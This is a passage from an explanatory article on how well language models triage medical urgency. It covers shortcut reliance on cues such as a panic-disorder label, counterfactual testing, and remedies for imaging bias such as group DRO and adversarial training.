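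A forced choice is also realistic for some uses. A nurse who assigns an ESI level has to pick one of five numbers, and software doing the same job would too. If a model in such a system wrote "go to the emergency room" but selected the letter for "within 48 hours", that would be a real fault, because the hospital's software would act on the letter.

### Where in the model does the format matter?

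In a May 2026 follow-up, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues examined the internal calculations of three small open models. They gave the models 60 vignettes reconstructed from the Mount Sinai test. They kept the clinical text the same and either added the multiple-choice instructions after it or left them out.

With naturally worded cases, switching from multiple choice to free answers raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 55.0% to 71.7%, but lowered that of the larger Gemma 3 12B from 81.7% to 71.7%. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B also fell, by 6.7 points, though that change could be due to chance.

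A language model turns each piece of text it reads into long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from these numbers whether the reference level for a case included emergency care. Using the numbers from the clinical description, the classifier had an AUC of at least 0.95 for every model and both formats. Using the numbers from the last point before the model began its answer, its AUC was about 0.87 for Gemma 4B, 0.80 to 0.84 for Gemma 12B, and close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing, for Qwen.

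By that point in the multiple-choice version, the internal features that the researchers had linked to medical content were inactive. In the two Gemma models, features that responded most to the instructions made up over 91% of the measurable direct contributions to the choice of letter. The researchers conclude that the format mostly affects how a model turns its reading of the case into an answer, not how it reads the case.

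This is plausible, but parts of the evidence are weaker than they look. These models read from left to right, so they processed the description before they reached the instructions, which largely guarantees similar results for that part of the text. Information about urgency also faded before free answers, so fading alone cannot explain why the two formats gave different results. When the team altered some format-related features in Gemma 4B, at most two of its 60 answers changed, which gives little reason to think that those features caused the errors.

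When Fraile Navarro and colleagues changed which letter stood for which level of urgency, Gemma 4B's average accuracy rose to 69.8%, nearly as high as when it answered in free text. Its problem was largely with the original assignment of letters. In the 14 cases it got right only in free text, its lettered answer had been "within weeks" instead of "within 24 to 48 hours". The follow-up did not report whether a relative's reassurance affected these results.

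### Do other chatbots under-triage as often?

Most other tests have found lower rates of under-triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 112 fictional psychiatric cases. Each model received one long message with all the facts it needed and chose among four levels of urgency. The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), though the confidence interval runs from 1.8% to 15.9%. Of their 786 errors, 763 were over-triage. The models did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, getting only 19.6% correct.

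When the researchers in this study replaced the four levels in the prompt with a request for a one-sentence recommendation, the models recognised about the same share of emergencies (96.2%, compared with 94.4%). So forcing models to answer with a letter had a large effect on one asthma case, but that effect does not extend to every kind of emergency.

The few misses resembled the asthma errors. The models often identified a patient as severely unwell, but justified waiting a day or two because the patient was not actively suicidal or violent. They also reported high confidence for all 23 missed emergencies. In the Mount Sinai study, stated confidence did not predict correct answers either, after the researchers adjusted for differences between vignettes.

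Weilnhammer and colleagues also report that OpenEvidence, a system that bases its answers on medical literature, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on the Mount Sinai benchmark. All its errors were on the symptom-only versions, whereas ChatGPT Health had made more errors on emergencies when it had objective data.

Newer models still miss some respiratory emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged high-risk respiratory problems in 4 of 50 answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 of 50 and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50. A few answers in the study contained no explicit recommendation, so the models were probably free to answer in their own words.

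### Tests on real patients' records

With real records, researchers don't choose the cases, but the right answer is harder to know. Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, used 16,107 consecutive walk-in visits by adults to a German emergency department. Agreement with the nurses' ESI levels, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Only a prompt that took the model through the decision step by step reached the top of that range. Answers also varied between repeated runs in 23% of cases. As with the MIMIC records, the reference was the nurse's own decision, so it included any mistakes the nurses made.

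In a small study of chest pain, some AI set-ups tended to recommend too much care and others too little. *Policy-Anchored Evaluation of Large Language Model Disposition Recommendations for ED Chest Pain* (Lutz, Teigman and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, compared five set-ups on 21 real and 10 invented cases. The systems had to recommend where each patient should go, from discharge to intensive care. ChatGPT with no extra material recommended too much care in 22 cases and too little in 3. One set-up that also had a national guideline and the hospital's own policy tended to recommend too little. So did OpenEvidence, which made 14 errors of too little care and 6 of too much.

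Lutz and colleagues attribute this reversal mainly to the systems sending patients to an observation pathway that the hospital did not have. Some of the apparent under-triage was therefore a mismatch with the options available there. Two emergency physicians agreed on 30 of the 31 cases, so the task was not too ambiguous for people who knew the hospital.

The strongest evidence of good performance comes from a study by Brodeur and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026. They gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of real patients from a Boston emergency department, as those records stood at three points between triage and admission. Physicians rated the diagnoses without knowing whether each came from a person or a model. At triage, when the records contained the least information, the model named the correct diagnosis or one very close to it for about two-thirds of patients, compared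 with roughly half for each of two attending physicians.

This result makes it hard to argue that language models can't reason about real emergency patients. It doesn't contradict the triage studies, because it concerns diagnosis rather than urgency, and the model had no clear advantage in including the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss.

### Which of these tests contain confounded cases?

Most of these studies cannot show how a chatbot would triage the woman with chest pain and a history of panic disorder. The German records almost certainly include patients like her, but the researchers report no separate results for them.

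The smaller studies may contain no such emergencies. If, for example, 7 of Lutz and colleagues' 21 real patients had a history of anxiety, and each had a 5% chance of a cardiac cause, there would be about a 70% chance that none of the seven had one. Brodeur and colleagues' sample was larger but still included fewer than 100 patients.

The psychiatric test comes closer in some ways because it includes people whose confusion has a physical cause and people whose substance use or eating disorder is damaging their physical health. A model could mistake a medical emergency in these cases for a purely psychiatric one. But Weilnhammer and colleagues did not test misleading information or include matching versions of these cases without the psychiatric cue. Their anxiety cases concern only worsening mental health, so they probably don't include a heart attack that looks like panic.

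Only the Mount Sinai prompts describe the same physical emergency with and without a potentially misleading cue. Better tests are also built on such counterfactual pairs, but the cue here is a relative's opinion, not a diagnosis in the patient's record. None of the Mount Sinai scenarios appears to combine a psychiatric history with a physical emergency. The direct evidence that reassurance can mislead a chatbot in a clear emergency therefore consists mainly of 32 answers from Claude Opus 4.6 about two patients.

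## How can reliance on a cue be detected before a system is used?

Average scores can hide a system's reliance on a cue such as a panic label, so testers have to look for it deliberately. They can run the system on different patients, change the cue to see whether the answer changes, or examine the numbers inside the model. All of these methods can miss a shortcut, and most can also suggest one that isn't there.

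### Other hospitals and groups of patients

The most familiar check is to test the model at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. A large drop in performance, like those for pneumonia and COVID-19 on chest X-rays, shows that something the model learned does not hold there, but doesn't identify what. The new hospital may define the disease differently or see milder cases, and either could lower the score of a model that uses no shortcut. A steady score doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because some cues, such as chest drains, appear with the disease at every hospital.

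Results by subgroup are more informative if somebody already suspects a cue. The tester can compare the model's results for ill patients with and without the cue, as researchers did for collapsed lungs with and without drains. But the data must record which patients have the cue, and the subgroups are often small. Suppose a test set includes 100 emergencies in people with panic disorder, and a model recognises 80 of them. The 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 87%, so the true rate could be close to that of other patients or far below it. People with panic disorder may also differ from other patients in age, sex and symptoms, any of which could explain a gap.

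### A worked test with 100 pairs

Counterfactual pairs avoid that problem because each patient is compared with themselves. In this invented example, researchers describe each of 100 emergencies twice, once with the remark "she has panic attacks" and once without it. Clinicians agree that every version needs emergency care. The table shows how often a model recommends that care.

| | Correct with the remark | Wrong with the remark |
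|---|---|---|
| **Correct without the remark** | 78 | 12 |
| **Wrong without the remark** | 2 | 8 |

The remark turns 12 correct answers into advice that is not urgent enough and corrects two wrong ones, so accuracy falls by 10 points, from 90% to 80%. The other 86 pairs say nothing about the direction of the effect. If the remark made no difference, each of the 14 changed pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of at least 12 heads in 14 tosses is

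(91 + 14 + 1) / 16,384 = 0.0065

Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives p = 0.013. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. An exact test that ignored the pairing and treated the two sets of answers as coming from unrelated patients would give a p-value of about 0.07.

An ordinary test would almost certainly miss the effect. If 5% of patients carry the label, a 10-point drop among them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.5 points. In a test of 1,000 patients, that is five more errors, and random variation in which patients are included could easily change the total by more.

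The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If most of the 12 lost answers came from variants of a single case, the p-value would mean very little. Smaller effects also need more pairs. If the remark made 5% of answers wrong and corrected 1%, 100 pairs would typically give five losses and one gain, with p = 0.22, while 300 pairs would give 15 losses and three gains, with p = 0.008. Testers should report changes in both directions, because 12 losses and 12 gains would leave accuracy unchanged even though the remark changed nearly a quarter of the answers.

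Deleting or moving a cue works in much the same way, but the edit can introduce a new cue. If a tester covers a chest drain with a black patch, the model may respond to the patch, which no training image contained. Testers can guard against this by comparing the edit's effect with that of random edits of the same size, as the COVID-19 researchers did. Deleting a cue can also leave the model's output unchanged because the same information appears elsewhere, as with the chief complaint in Srirag and colleagues' triage conversations.

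### When the right answer should change

A model could pass the worked test by ignoring the patient's history, or by sending everybody to hospital. To catch this, a test also needs pairs in which the edit should change the answer. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 such pairs, covering 49 diseases, in *MedEinst*. They used an LLM to write each case as a first-person story, then to replace only the details that distinguished the correct diagnosis from its closest rival, so that the rival became correct.

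GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly. When the evidence in those cases changed, it kept the old diagnosis 51.9% of the time, switched to the correct one about 29% of the time, and switched to another wrong one about 19% of the time. It diagnosed both versions correctly in 15.8% of all pairs. Models did especially badly on diseases such as pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, which share symptoms with flu or anxiety.

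Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% valid. But they answered yes-or-no questions about the pairs instead of diagnosing the cases themselves, so the study doesn't show how often a doctor would make the same mistake. Chen and colleagues also chose cases in which the source data gave the correct diagnosis and its rival almost equal probability. If the originals were that ambiguous, a model may have solved some of them by luck, but keeping the old diagnosis once the evidence favoured the rival would still be an error.

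Models should not be ranked by the share of old diagnoses they keep. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, kept only 36.7% of old diagnoses, but it had solved just 14.9% of the original versions and got both versions right in 3.2% of pairs, far fewer than GPT-5.

### Heat maps and probes

A heat map colours each part of an image according to how strongly it influenced the model's output. A bright spot over a metal marker in the corner is a good reason to remove the marker and test again. A bright spot over the lung is harder to interpret, because the model may be responding to a chest drain that lies in the same place as the trapped air. Other cues have no particular location. A model that can recognise the hospital from almost any part of an X-ray could rely on that cue even if its heat map highlighted the lungs.

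A probe is a small model that testers train to predict something, such as a patient's age, from the numbers inside a larger model. If the probe succeeds, those numbers contain the information, but the larger model may not use it. A probe can also succeed for trivial reasons. In Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, probes perfectly distinguished prompts that described missed cases as worse from prompts that described false alarms as worse. In the early layers, this was largely because the two kinds of prompt used different words.

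Automated detectors can also raise false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* tested 12 of them on artificial data, and three reported a shortcut in every test that contained none. The false alarms disappeared when the researchers required at least seven detectors to agree. But only five detectors responded to the weakest shortcuts, so this rule would have missed them.

### Shortcut testing

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to check whether the information a probe finds affects a model's errors. They trained many versions of a model that differed in how strongly they encoded an attribute, such as age, and checked whether fairness changed with the strength of the encoding. They applied the method to effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

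1. Train a network to detect effusion on chest X-rays, and add a second output that predicts the patient's age from the same internal features.
2. Multiply the age output's corrections to those features by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the network encode age more strongly, and a negative one reverses the corrections and removes information about age. The team used 25 factors and trained five networks with each, for a total of 125.
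3. Freeze each network's features and train a probe to predict age from them. The probe's average error shows how much information about age is left. A network trained only to predict age was wrong by 6.4 years on average, and guessing the average age for everyone was wrong by 13.6 years.
4. Measure how much the network's error rates vary with age. Brown and colleagues fitted one curve to the detection rate among patients with effusion and another to the false-alarm rate among those without it, then averaged the steepness of the two. A result of 0 means no steady change with age, and 0.02 means a change of about 22% per decade of life.
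5. Leave out networks with an AUC below 0.8, and calculate the rank correlation between the probe's error and the measure of unfairness. A negative correlation means that networks with less information about age tend to be fairer, which indicates a shortcut.

The researchers first checked the method by dropping some patients from the training data to widen or remove the age difference between people with and without effusion. They also applied the method to a model that recognises skin conditions, including acne.

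| Task and training data | Difference in average age | Rank correlation | Shortcut reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 (p = 0.016) | Yes |
| Effusion, age gap widened | 11.2 years | −0.67 (p < 0.001) | Yes |
| Effusion, ages balanced | about 0 | 0.12 (p = 0.22) | No |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 (p = 0.075) | No |

Widening the age gap in the training data raised the average AUC from 0.882 to 0.901 but made the networks much less fair, so someone choosing between the training sets by AUC would have picked the worse one. A probe is not enough either, because networks that encode age about equally strongly can use it differently. Among networks whose probes estimated age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the widened gap.

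In another set of X-rays, the team found that models detecting an enlarged heart were less fair if they encoded race more strongly.

The acne result is less clear than it appears in the table. Its correlation is nearly the same as the one in the original effusion data, and the two verdicts differ mainly because one p-value fell just below 0.05 and the other just above it. The p-values also depend on how many networks the team trained, and the same weak correlation across 500 networks would count as significant. There is firmer evidence that age had a strong effect when the researchers built a large age gap into the effusion data.

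The method can detect a shortcut but not measure how much harm it does, and it works only for attributes recorded in the data. Small groups of patients can make the fairness measure unreliable. Someone must also decide how much an attribute has to improve accuracy before its use counts as legitimate. Because the method requires retraining, it suits developers better than a hospital that has bought a finished system.

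### Passing an exam without the question

A benchmark can contain shortcuts, so a high score may partly reflect skill at taking tests. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge*, tested this with a fictional organ, the Glianorex. A physician invented its basic anatomy and diseases, and GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded these into textbooks and wrote 488 four-option questions based on the textbooks. The models tested, mostly from 2024, averaged 64% without having seen the textbooks. Two physicians who answered 100 of the questions each scored 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

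The researchers then gave DeepSeek-V3 only the answer options. It still chose correctly 46.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% when it also had the question. Its written reasoning sometimes included explicit test-taking tricks, such as the idea that highly specific answers are often correct in exams. The model did not systematically favour the longest or shortest option.

These results show that questions of this kind can contain clues to their answers, but they don't show how much real exam scores are inflated. Language models wrote the questions, and other language models may recognise patterns in the wording that doctors don't notice. A model can also draw sensible conclusions from medical terms in an invented question. Griot and colleagues found that models with higher scores on real exam questions also did better on the fictional ones, which could reflect either test-taking skill or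 better general reasoning.

Changing the answer options can make guessing harder. MetaMedQA, a benchmark described in *Medmarks* (2026), adds "None of the above" and "I don't know / cannot answer" to medical exam questions and includes some unanswerable questions. Griot and colleagues cite earlier work in which models struggled to recognise such questions. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) requires models to give the answer itself instead of its letter and, for some questions, to identify every correct statement. With five statements, a random selection has a 1 in 31 chance of being right, compared with 1 in 5 for a single choice.

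Testers can run a similar check on questions about images, such as X-rays, by removing the image. If the model still answers well above chance, it must be getting some of the answers from the wording of the questions. The test then can't show that the model can read X-rays, although the model may still use the image when it has one.

### Giving errors different costs

*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) penalizes some errors more than others, whereas accuracy counts an unnecessary referral and a missed case of meningitis equally. Gabriel and Olawuyi work for Iyawo Health, a company that runs a clinical AI platform in Nigerian clinics. The benchmark contains 200 invented patients with fever, based on statistics from real visits. For each patient, a model must choose between treatment at the clinic, referral today and immediate referral.

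| Correct decision | Cost of "treat here" | Cost of "refer today" | Cost of "refer now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat here (40 patients) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Refer today (60 patients) | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Refer now (100 patients) | 20 | 8 | 0 |

The expected cost is the average of these costs over all patients. The results below come from applying the table to the models' reported answers. The ranges cover every possible split of the mildest cases' unnecessary referrals between "today" and "now".

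| System | Accuracy | Emergencies referred now | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 100% | 0.71 to 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 100% | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 23% | about 3.8 |
| Refer everyone now | 50% | 100% | 1.20 |

Llama 3.3 70B is the most accurate, but Claude's errors do less harm because they are mostly unnecessary escalations. If each unnecessary escalation were four times as harmful, perhaps because the nearest hospital was full, Llama 3.3 70B's errors would do the least harm. The best system therefore depends on a judgement about harm, as does the threshold for a work-up.

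A lenient score can hide under-triage. The first version of the benchmark counted a response to an emergency as safe unless the model kept the patient at the clinic. All three models scored 100% by that standard, although Llama 3.1 8B had assigned 77 of the 100 emergencies to "refer today".

Gabriel and Olawuyi report average costs of 1.86 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.91 for Claude, but these averages do not follow from the published costs and answers, which put the two models in the opposite order. Gabriel and Olawuyi also list Llama 3.3 70B among the models that systematically downgrade emergencies, although it referred all 100 immediately.

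A hospital might tell a model in the prompt how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, so that the model can adjust its answers. Liu and colleagues tried this with four older open-weight models, which classified 768 women as being at high or low risk of diabetes. In each prompt, they described one kind of error as worse than the other, by a ratio of up to 20 to 1. A model should have leaned further towards "high" as misses became worse, and further towards "low" as false alarms did.

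The models did both in only two of 12 combinations of model and wording, which were the two larger models with the original wording rather than either paraphrase. In most of the other combinations, a bigger number pushed the model in the same direction regardless of which error the number described.

This is partly a problem with the task, because "high risk" can mean a high probability, which does not depend on the consequences of an error. Asking whether to order a test would have been fairer. The models also answered without reasoning first, so newer systems may do better. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that a sentence about the consequences of errors will have the intended effect. It should also check what a model does when the prompt doesn't mention them, since the four models then wrongly flagged between 51% and 72% of the women who did not develop diabetes.

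### A test for the woman with chest pain

In a sound test of the panic label, emergency physicians would first judge how urgent each version in a pair is, without seeing the other version or the researchers' answer. If the physicians disagree about whether the label matters in a case, the test can't fairly count either answer from the model as wrong.

In some pairs, such as those where the patient's ECG suggests a heart attack, the label should make no difference. In others, a change in the history should alter the advice. For example, a breathless patient who has just had surgery needs more urgent assessment for a blood clot than one who hasn't. The test also needs to include patients with panic attacks who can safely stay at home, so that over-triage counts against the model.

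Testers should let the model answer in free text, because making it choose a lettered option can change its advice, as the dispute over ChatGPT Health showed. Clinicians can then judge the urgency of each answer without knowing which version of the case produced it. If the finished product will have to choose from a fixed set of urgency levels, testers should try that format too.

Finally, the model should be able to ask questions. A person or program playing the patient can work from a fixed sheet of facts and reveal some of them only when asked. The two conversations in a pair will soon differ in more than the label, so each version needs several runs. These differences are acceptable because if the label stops the model from asking about the pain, that is part of the effect being tested. The transcripts will show whether a model that missed the heart attack never asked about sweating,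 or learned about it and still attributed the pain to panic.

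## What reduces reliance on a cue, and at what cost?

To reduce a model's reliance on a misleading cue, developers can change the training data, the training method or the system around the model. All three have drawbacks, because a cue that misleads in some patients usually helps in others.

### Finding patients who break the pattern

The most direct remedy is to collect cases in which the cue appears without the disease or the disease without the cue. In the invented example of the metal marker on chest X-rays, these were the 50 ill patients without a marker and the 50 well patients with one. If the hospital added 400 more of each, the marker would be equally common in ill and well patients, and a network would have to rely on the shadow in the lung. Its accuracy on the training hospital's usual patients would fall from 90% to 85%, but its accuracy at the second hospital would rise from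 50% to 85%.

Few hospitals could find 800 such patients. Developers can instead make the 100 exceptions count nine times as much in training (reweighting) or show the network extra copies of them (oversampling). Either method removes the correlation but adds no new information. Those 100 patients then carry half the total weight, so the result depends heavily on who they happen to be. By a standard formula, the 1,000 weighted patients provide about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones.

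No fixed proportion of counterexamples is always enough to stop a model from relying on a shortcut. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) reports that language models needed fewer counterexamples to stop using shortcuts that were easy to learn. For some shortcuts that were harder to learn, changing the proportion did not solve the problem.

Developers can also edit the cue out of existing images. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) warns that random edits may hide small signs of disease, while targeted edits require developers to know what the shortcut is. Software that automatically erases a chest drain might also erase the thin rim of air beside it. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, simulated such mistakes with a simple linear model. One bad edit among 1,000 examples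 reduced accuracy in the worst-off group to zero, but only when the training data were otherwise free of noise. Limiting the size of the model's weights made it more tolerant of bad edits.

If the label is the problem, developers can replace it, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they predicted chronic conditions instead of cost. Deleting a sensitive input is a weaker remedy. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that models can infer race from medical images even when nobody supplies it.

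### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which lets a network do badly on a small group if it does well on a large one. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over *θ* of [ max over *g* of *L*(*θ*, *g*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the network's weights, *g* for a group of patients and *L*(*θ*, *g*) for the average loss in that group. Developers usually define a group for each combination of label and cue. In the marker example this gives four groups, and developers can use error rates in place of the loss.

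| Group at the training hospital | Patients | Errors of the marker rule | Errors of the shadow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, with marker | 450 | 0% | 15% |
| Ill, without marker | 50 | 100% | 15% |
| Well, with marker | 50 | 100% | 15% |
| Well, without marker | 450 | 0% | 15% |
| **Average** | 1,000 | 10% | 15% |
| **Worst group** | | 100% | 15% |

The marker rule has the better average, and the shadow rule has the better worst group.

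Group DRO alone is not enough for a large network. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. With standard settings, accuracy in the worst group was 41.1% for both ordinary training and group DRO. The networks had fitted nearly every training image, so the training loss was close to zero in all groups and group DRO had little left to reduce. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for ordinary training.

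Average accuracy was 93.5% with group DRO and 95.8% without it. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early instead of using the penalty, group DRO lowered average accuracy by one to three points across three tasks. The method also needs a record of the cue for every training image, so it can't correct a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

### Removing information about age, sex or race

Another approach, adversarial training, penalises a network for encoding an attribute such as sex. Brown and colleagues used the same idea in their shortcut test when they reversed the gradients from the age output.

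Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested these methods by training 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston. Their study, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, was led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It measured a "fairness gap", the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients whom a network wrongly classified as healthy. With ordinary training, the gap between adults under 40 and those over 80 reached 30 percentage points.

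Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in networks that identified X-rays with no abnormal finding, and 0.59 for sex in networks that detected a collapsed lung. This suggests that the networks used these attributes as shortcuts, though another difference between them, such as training time, could have affected both encoding and fairness.

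On new patients from the same hospital, correction worked well. For an enlarged heart, ordinary training left a 20-point gap between the age groups, and both group DRO and adversarial training could close it with a similar AUC. But the fairer networks' probabilities were less consistent, so a score of 10% could mean different real risks in younger and older patients, and precision fell for some tasks. Yang and colleagues add that equalising error rates can make a model worse for everyone, and that removing an attribute makes little sense where it directly affects the disease, as sex does in breast cancer.

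### What happened at new hospitals?

The team then tested the networks on five other collections of X-rays, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Accuracy in Boston predicted accuracy elsewhere well, but fairness in Boston often did not predict fairness elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak.

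A network trained in California to identify X-rays with no abnormal finding wrongly cleared ill men and ill women about equally often there. That balance did not hold in Boston, where the error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women.

When the researchers selected networks using only the Boston data, picking those that encoded the least information about an attribute led to smaller fairness gaps elsewhere than picking the fairest ones. Adversarial training also did best at new sites. The published p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, exaggerate the certainty. They are too small to come from the 42 settings compared, and the calculation probably treated 1,000 random resamples of those settings as separate observations. Trafton's MIT News article, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, describes adversarial training's advantage over methods such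 as group DRO as slight. In it, study co-author Haoran Zhang advises hospitals to test outside models on their own patients and, if they have enough data, to train their own models.

Newer work has not settled whether corrections transfer. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared remedies on a task where sex predicted fluid around the lungs in 95% of the training images. They tested the networks on the original mix of patients and on a sample with the correlation reversed. Two remedies split a network's features into one set for the diagnosis and another for sex, and penalise statistical dependence between them.

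| Method | AUC, original mix | AUC, correlation reversed | Accuracy of predicting sex from the diagnostic features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Oversampling | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Oversampling and distance-correlation penalty | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

With ordinary training, the model did worse than guessing once the correlation was reversed. Oversampling recovered almost all of the lost performance, although the model's features still contained information about sex. The correction also did not reduce performance on the original mix of patients, because that mix lacked the extreme correlation in the training data. But all the images came from the same source, so Müller and Berens tested a simulated change in patients, not a new hospital.

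Large pretrained models have not solved the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that one such model missed disease more often in women, younger people and Black patients. Its fairness gaps were consistently larger than those of radiologists.

### Why removing one cue can expose another

When Koback and colleagues tried to remove site cues from knee X-rays, their networks learned others. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, using edited photographs of cars. The task was to tell city cars from country cars. The background matched the type of car in 95% of the training images, and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matched it in 95%.

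| Training method | Accuracy on the usual mix | Drop with unusual background | Drop with unusual object | Drop with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Group DRO, background recorded | 96.0% | 4.2 points | 26.9 points | 56.5 points |
| Group DRO, object recorded | 95.7% | 31.4 points | 0.5 points | 54.9 points |
| Group DRO, both recorded | 91.6% | 10.9 points | 3.6 points | 16.4 points |

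Correcting for one cue roughly doubled the loss from the other. Correcting for both worked much better but lowered accuracy by six points on the usual mix.

Alavi offers an explanation in which each feature adds to or subtracts from a total score. In an invented example, a network reads chest X-rays and counts the lung shadow for 3 points, the metal marker for 2 and a portable machine for 4. It adds a feature's points when the feature is present, subtracts them when it is absent, and classifies the patient as ill if the total is positive. All four patients below are ill and have the shadow.

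| Patient | Both cues in use | Marker removed | Portable machine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker and portable machine | +9 | +7 | +5 |
| Marker only | +1 | −1 | +5 |
| Portable machine only | +5 | +7 | +1 |
| Neither | −3 | −1 | +1 |

Removing the marker causes the network to miss the second patient, even if its reliance on the portable machine does not increase, because the marker had been offsetting the machine's misleading absence. Removing the machine instead lets the network diagnose all four patients correctly, because the shadow outweighs the marker, the only other cue.

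In Alavi's model, removing a cue can harm some groups but never lowers accuracy in the worst-performing group. The car results fit this, because the accuracy drop for images with two unusual cues shrank even when only one cue was recorded. Real networks are more complicated, so developers should recheck every group after each correction, including groups that did well before.

### Judging urgency before diagnosis

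A company that builds a triage chatbot on someone else's language model often can't retrain it, and instructions to avoid bias have had mixed results. The company can still change how the system uses the model, for example by judging urgency separately. For the woman with chest pain, one part of the system would receive her symptoms and vital signs, but not the panic label or a list of likely diagnoses, and set a minimum level of urgency. Another part would read everything and suggest diagnoses. Her history could raise the urgency, as recent surgery would, but not lower it.

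In a two-part system, the first part must not receive the cue in any form. In Zuo and colleagues' system, the patient's theory still reached the second model through the transcript.

This design discards any correct information the label gives about lower risk. For example, the younger, lower-risk patient described earlier would get a work-up that the panic label had made unnecessary. A search found no trial of separate urgency judgements in language models, or of the fixed red-flag rules described next, so the size of either benefit is unknown.

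### Sending every red flag to emergency care

Language models can list red flags and still recommend too little urgency, as in the asthma case. A fixed rule would close that gap, because the model would only have to find the red flags and ordinary software would apply the rule to select the action. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a benchmark of 4,249 management decisions in which 76.6% of errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. A rule that adds an action could prevent some errors of this kind.

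Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 people describe chest pain to a chatbot and 200 of them have an emergency. The chatbot sends 160 of the 200 to emergency care, along with 1,960 people who don't need it. The company then adds a rule that sends in anyone who reports sweating, breathlessness or fainting. Among the people the chatbot would have kept at home, the rule applies to 30 of the 40 with an emergency and 2,400 of the 7,840 without one. A narrower rule, which requires both sweating and breathlessness, applies to 24 of the 40 and 400 of the 7,840. The last two columns count a needless visit as 1 unit of harm.

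| System | Emergencies missed | Needless visits | Total harm if a miss counts as 49 | Total harm if a miss counts as 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 40 | 1,960 | 3,920 | 5,920 |
| With any red flag | 10 | 4,360 | 4,850 | 5,350 |
| With both red flags | 16 | 2,360 | 3,144 | 3,944 |
| Everyone sent in | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 |

The broad rule finds three-quarters of the missed emergencies but causes 80 needless visits for each one it finds. It does more harm than good if a missed emergency is 49 times as bad as a needless visit, but it helps if a missed emergency is 99 times as bad. The narrower rule is better in both cases, and it would still catch the woman with panic disorder, who has both symptoms.

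The table assigns the same harm to every needless visit. In a crowded department, thousands of extra visits would also make other patients wait, so the broad rule could do more harm than the table shows.

### Asking before answering

A red-flag rule would not have helped the 41-year-old woman with the headache, because she never mentioned that the pain had peaked within seconds. To catch such a case, a system has to ask how quickly the pain peaked.

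Models don't reliably recognise when they have too little information to decide. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a 2026 simulation of 1,000 headache consultations. When the researchers cut the history to 20% of the full information, the rate at which a model recognised that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

In a 2024 study, prompting models to gather more history lowered their diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%. A set interview structure seems to work better. In a randomised study of 13,917 people, published in 2026, chatbots that completed a systematic symptom interview before diagnosing outperformed those that let the user lead. Their lists of possible diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians working from the same conversations.

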